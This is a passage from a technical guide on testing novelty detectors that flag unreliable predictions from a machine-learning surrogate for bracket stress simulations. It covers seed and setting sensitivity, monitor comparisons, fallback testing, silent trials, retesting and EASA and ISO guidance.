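An isolation forest is built randomly, so its miss rate varies with the random seed. The engineer should fit it with perhaps 20 seeds and report the range of miss rates. If the 20 forests catch between 128 and 161 of the failures in the tuning data, the 161 mostly reflects a lucky seed and should not be reported alone. Using four times as many trees roughly halves the variation due to the seed.

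LOF always gives the same scores for the same data and $k$, but its results vary with $k$ and with the choice of training runs. The engineer should therefore repeat the test for a range of $k$, perhaps 10 to 40, and for different random selections of the fitting data. For isolation forest, the setting to vary is the subsample size, and 64, 128, 256 and 512 are reasonable values. If a detector meets the criteria at $k=20$ but fails at 18 and 22, its success at 20 probably depends on chance patterns in the tuning data. A setting in the middle of a wide range that meets the criteria is safer than the one with the best score.

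The predictive model also needs to be trained several times, because two neural networks trained on the same bracket runs with different seeds can make their large errors at different loads. The novelty scores of the raw inputs stay the same, but the large errors that the detector has to catch change.

Software can do much of this work. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that tunes and compares 19 monitors for neural networks that classify images. The user supplies a network, a set of familiar images and, optionally, an objective, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70 per cent of familiar ones. The tool searches for good settings at random, over a grid or by following the gradient of the objective. When it tunes for a particular kind of unfamiliar image, it chooses the settings using one set of examples and evaluates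 them on another. It reports results separately for each kind of unfamiliar image, because a single average can hide a monitor's weaknesses.

The table shows the AUROC of four of the monitors on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. GradNorm is a score based on the network's gradients.

| Unfamiliar images | GradNorm | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Highest class probability |
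|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Increased contrast | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Inverted colours | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Rotation | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Japanese characters | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

GradNorm was the best monitor on noise but among the worst on inverted colours, so an engineer who tested only on noise would have chosen badly.

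Some of the low values may simply come from software reading a score backwards. Two monitors that are not in the table, called energy and maximum logit, are both calculated from the network's raw outputs and usually rank images in nearly the same order. Yet their AUROCs add up to 1 in all five tests, as would happen if one of the two scores were reversed. With noise, for example, they are 0.65 and 0.35, and with inverted colours 0.21 and 0.79. Nearest-neighbour distance was below 0.5 in all five tests and might have the same problem. An AUROC far below 0.5 is a reason to check the direction of the score before drawing conclusions about the method.

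Azeem and colleagues measured how well monitors recognise unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues showed that this is a different task from catching wrong predictions. The 19 monitors don't include LOF or isolation forest, but users can add their own. An engineer could tune and test in the same order but label each test case by whether the prediction's error exceeds the limit.

### Testing the fallback and running a silent trial

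The complete system can fail even when the detector meets its targets, because the fallback also has errors and limits. Suppose the bracket team sends flagged designs to an experienced colleague instead of the full simulation, and the colleague wrongly approves 20 per cent of the bad predictions. Then 30 of the 150 bad predictions the detector caught still get through. With the 50 it missed, that makes 80 in 10,000, or 0.8 per cent instead of 0.5.

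The full simulation may fail to converge. If this happens for one flagged design in ten, 64 of the 640 flagged designs will have no answer, and the team needs a rule for them. Flags may also arrive in bursts. Spread evenly over a year, 640 flags amount to fewer than two a day. But if an optimiser produces 200 of them in one afternoon, the simulations will keep a single computer busy for 25 days, and someone may be tempted to skip them. The test should therefore run the model, the detector and the fallback together, with inputs arriving at the same speed and in the same order as they will in service.

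The next step is a silent trial, in which the detector scores real inputs and records its flags, but the team ignores them and follows its existing procedure, so a poor detector can't do any harm. The trial first shows whether the flag rate is close to the expected 6.4 per cent. If the detector flags 900 of 5,000 inputs instead of about 320, operating conditions differ from those in the calibration data, or there is a fault in how the inputs reach the detector. A common fault is a missing reading recorded as zero.

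Engineers also need true answers for some of the inputs that the detector did not flag. If they simulate only the flagged designs, they can count false alarms but not missed failures. The unflagged sample should be random and larger than might seem necessary. Finding no errors among 300 accepted predictions would support an error rate below 1 per cent, but if the true rate is 0.53 per cent, as in the example, there is only about a 20 per cent chance of that result. A sample of 2,000 would typically contain about 11 errors and give an upper bound on the error rate of about 0.9 per cent. Simulating that many designs takes 6,000 hours, so a team may prefer to spread the work over a longer trial.

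The team has to keep checking some accepted inputs at random after the detector goes into use. Otherwise, only flagged inputs get a true answer, so the team's records gradually fill with unusual cases and contain no evidence about the accepted ones.

### Retesting after a change

Any change to the predictive model, the sensors or the process can invalidate the test. Retraining the model changes which predictions are wrong, even if the detector and its scores stay the same. If the new training data include heavier loads, the detector has to be refitted too, or it will keep flagging loads that the model can now predict. A detector fitted to hidden-layer values needs refitting after every retraining, because retraining changes what those values represent. A replacement sensor with a slightly different offset, or a software update that changes a default setting, can suddenly raise the flag rate.

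The amount of retesting can depend on what changed. After a sensor replacement, fresh calibration data and a short silent trial may be enough. After the model is retrained, the engineer has to measure its errors on the test inputs again, but can reuse the simulation results if nobody has tuned anything to them. A new alloy or a new kind of machine requires repeating the whole procedure, starting with the error limit.

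### Official guidance

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on this subject. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which covers AI that assists people or works with them. The paper requires developers to define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the model is supposed to work. Objective EXP-05 is that the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs are within that domain, in both range and distribution.

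A range check covers the first half of that objective. LOF or isolation forest can help with the second half by recognising unusual combinations of inputs, but neither covers it completely, because a distribution can change without any single input being unusual. If every bracket load for a month were 14 kilonewtons, each would look normal on its own. To detect the change, developers need a record of scores or p-values over time. EXP-05 doesn't specify a method or an acceptable miss rate, so developers have to justify both.

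Input monitoring is also only one of several related EASA objectives. Others include indicating confidence in the output, monitoring both the outputs and that confidence, and recording the results. A novelty detector alone would leave most of these unmet, which fits the evidence that predictions can be wrong even for familiar inputs. The objectives for confidence, monitoring and recording apply again whenever there is a new installation, a new application, a new development environment, or new hardware or software for running the model.

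According to the concept paper, developers of a model that replaces a simulation should establish how accurate the simulation is and deal with the extra uncertainty that the model introduces. The simulation's own error lowers the limit on the model's error. If the bracket simulation can be 3 megapascals from the real stress and the design can tolerate 5, the model may differ from the simulation by only 2, because the two errors could add up. EASA also warns that such a model can be hard to build properly if behaviour changes abruptly within the design space, as it would with buckling. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, in *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, applied a similar approach to a network that predicts the lift and drag of a wing section. They estimated the uncertainty of both the flow simulation and the network, compared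 results with experiments, and examined the network's performance separately near the edges of its training data and inside them.

How much evidence a team needs depends partly on how it uses the model. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. A bracket model that only proposes designs, each of which then goes through the full simulation, would be close to this case, but a model whose prediction is the final stress figure would not. The paper also lists questions for regulators to ask developers, including whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions and how the developers will detect data drift after deployment.

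Some of these demands are hard to meet. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that EASA's guidelines require developers to show complete coverage of the operational design domain, with no critical gaps, and that existing methods struggle when there are many parameters. Dividing each of 20 input variables into ten bands gives $10^{20}$ combinations, too many to simulate. A novelty detector can flag inputs that fall in some of the gaps during operation, but it does not prove that the gaps are harmless.

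EASA's rules are still developing. In November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation and further AI techniques, and took comments until 12 August.

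Road vehicles have separate standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function performs inadequately, for example because a perception system misreads an unusual scene. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in vehicles. Both also cover what manufacturers do once vehicles are on the road, when a record of flagged inputs can help them find conditions their tests missed.
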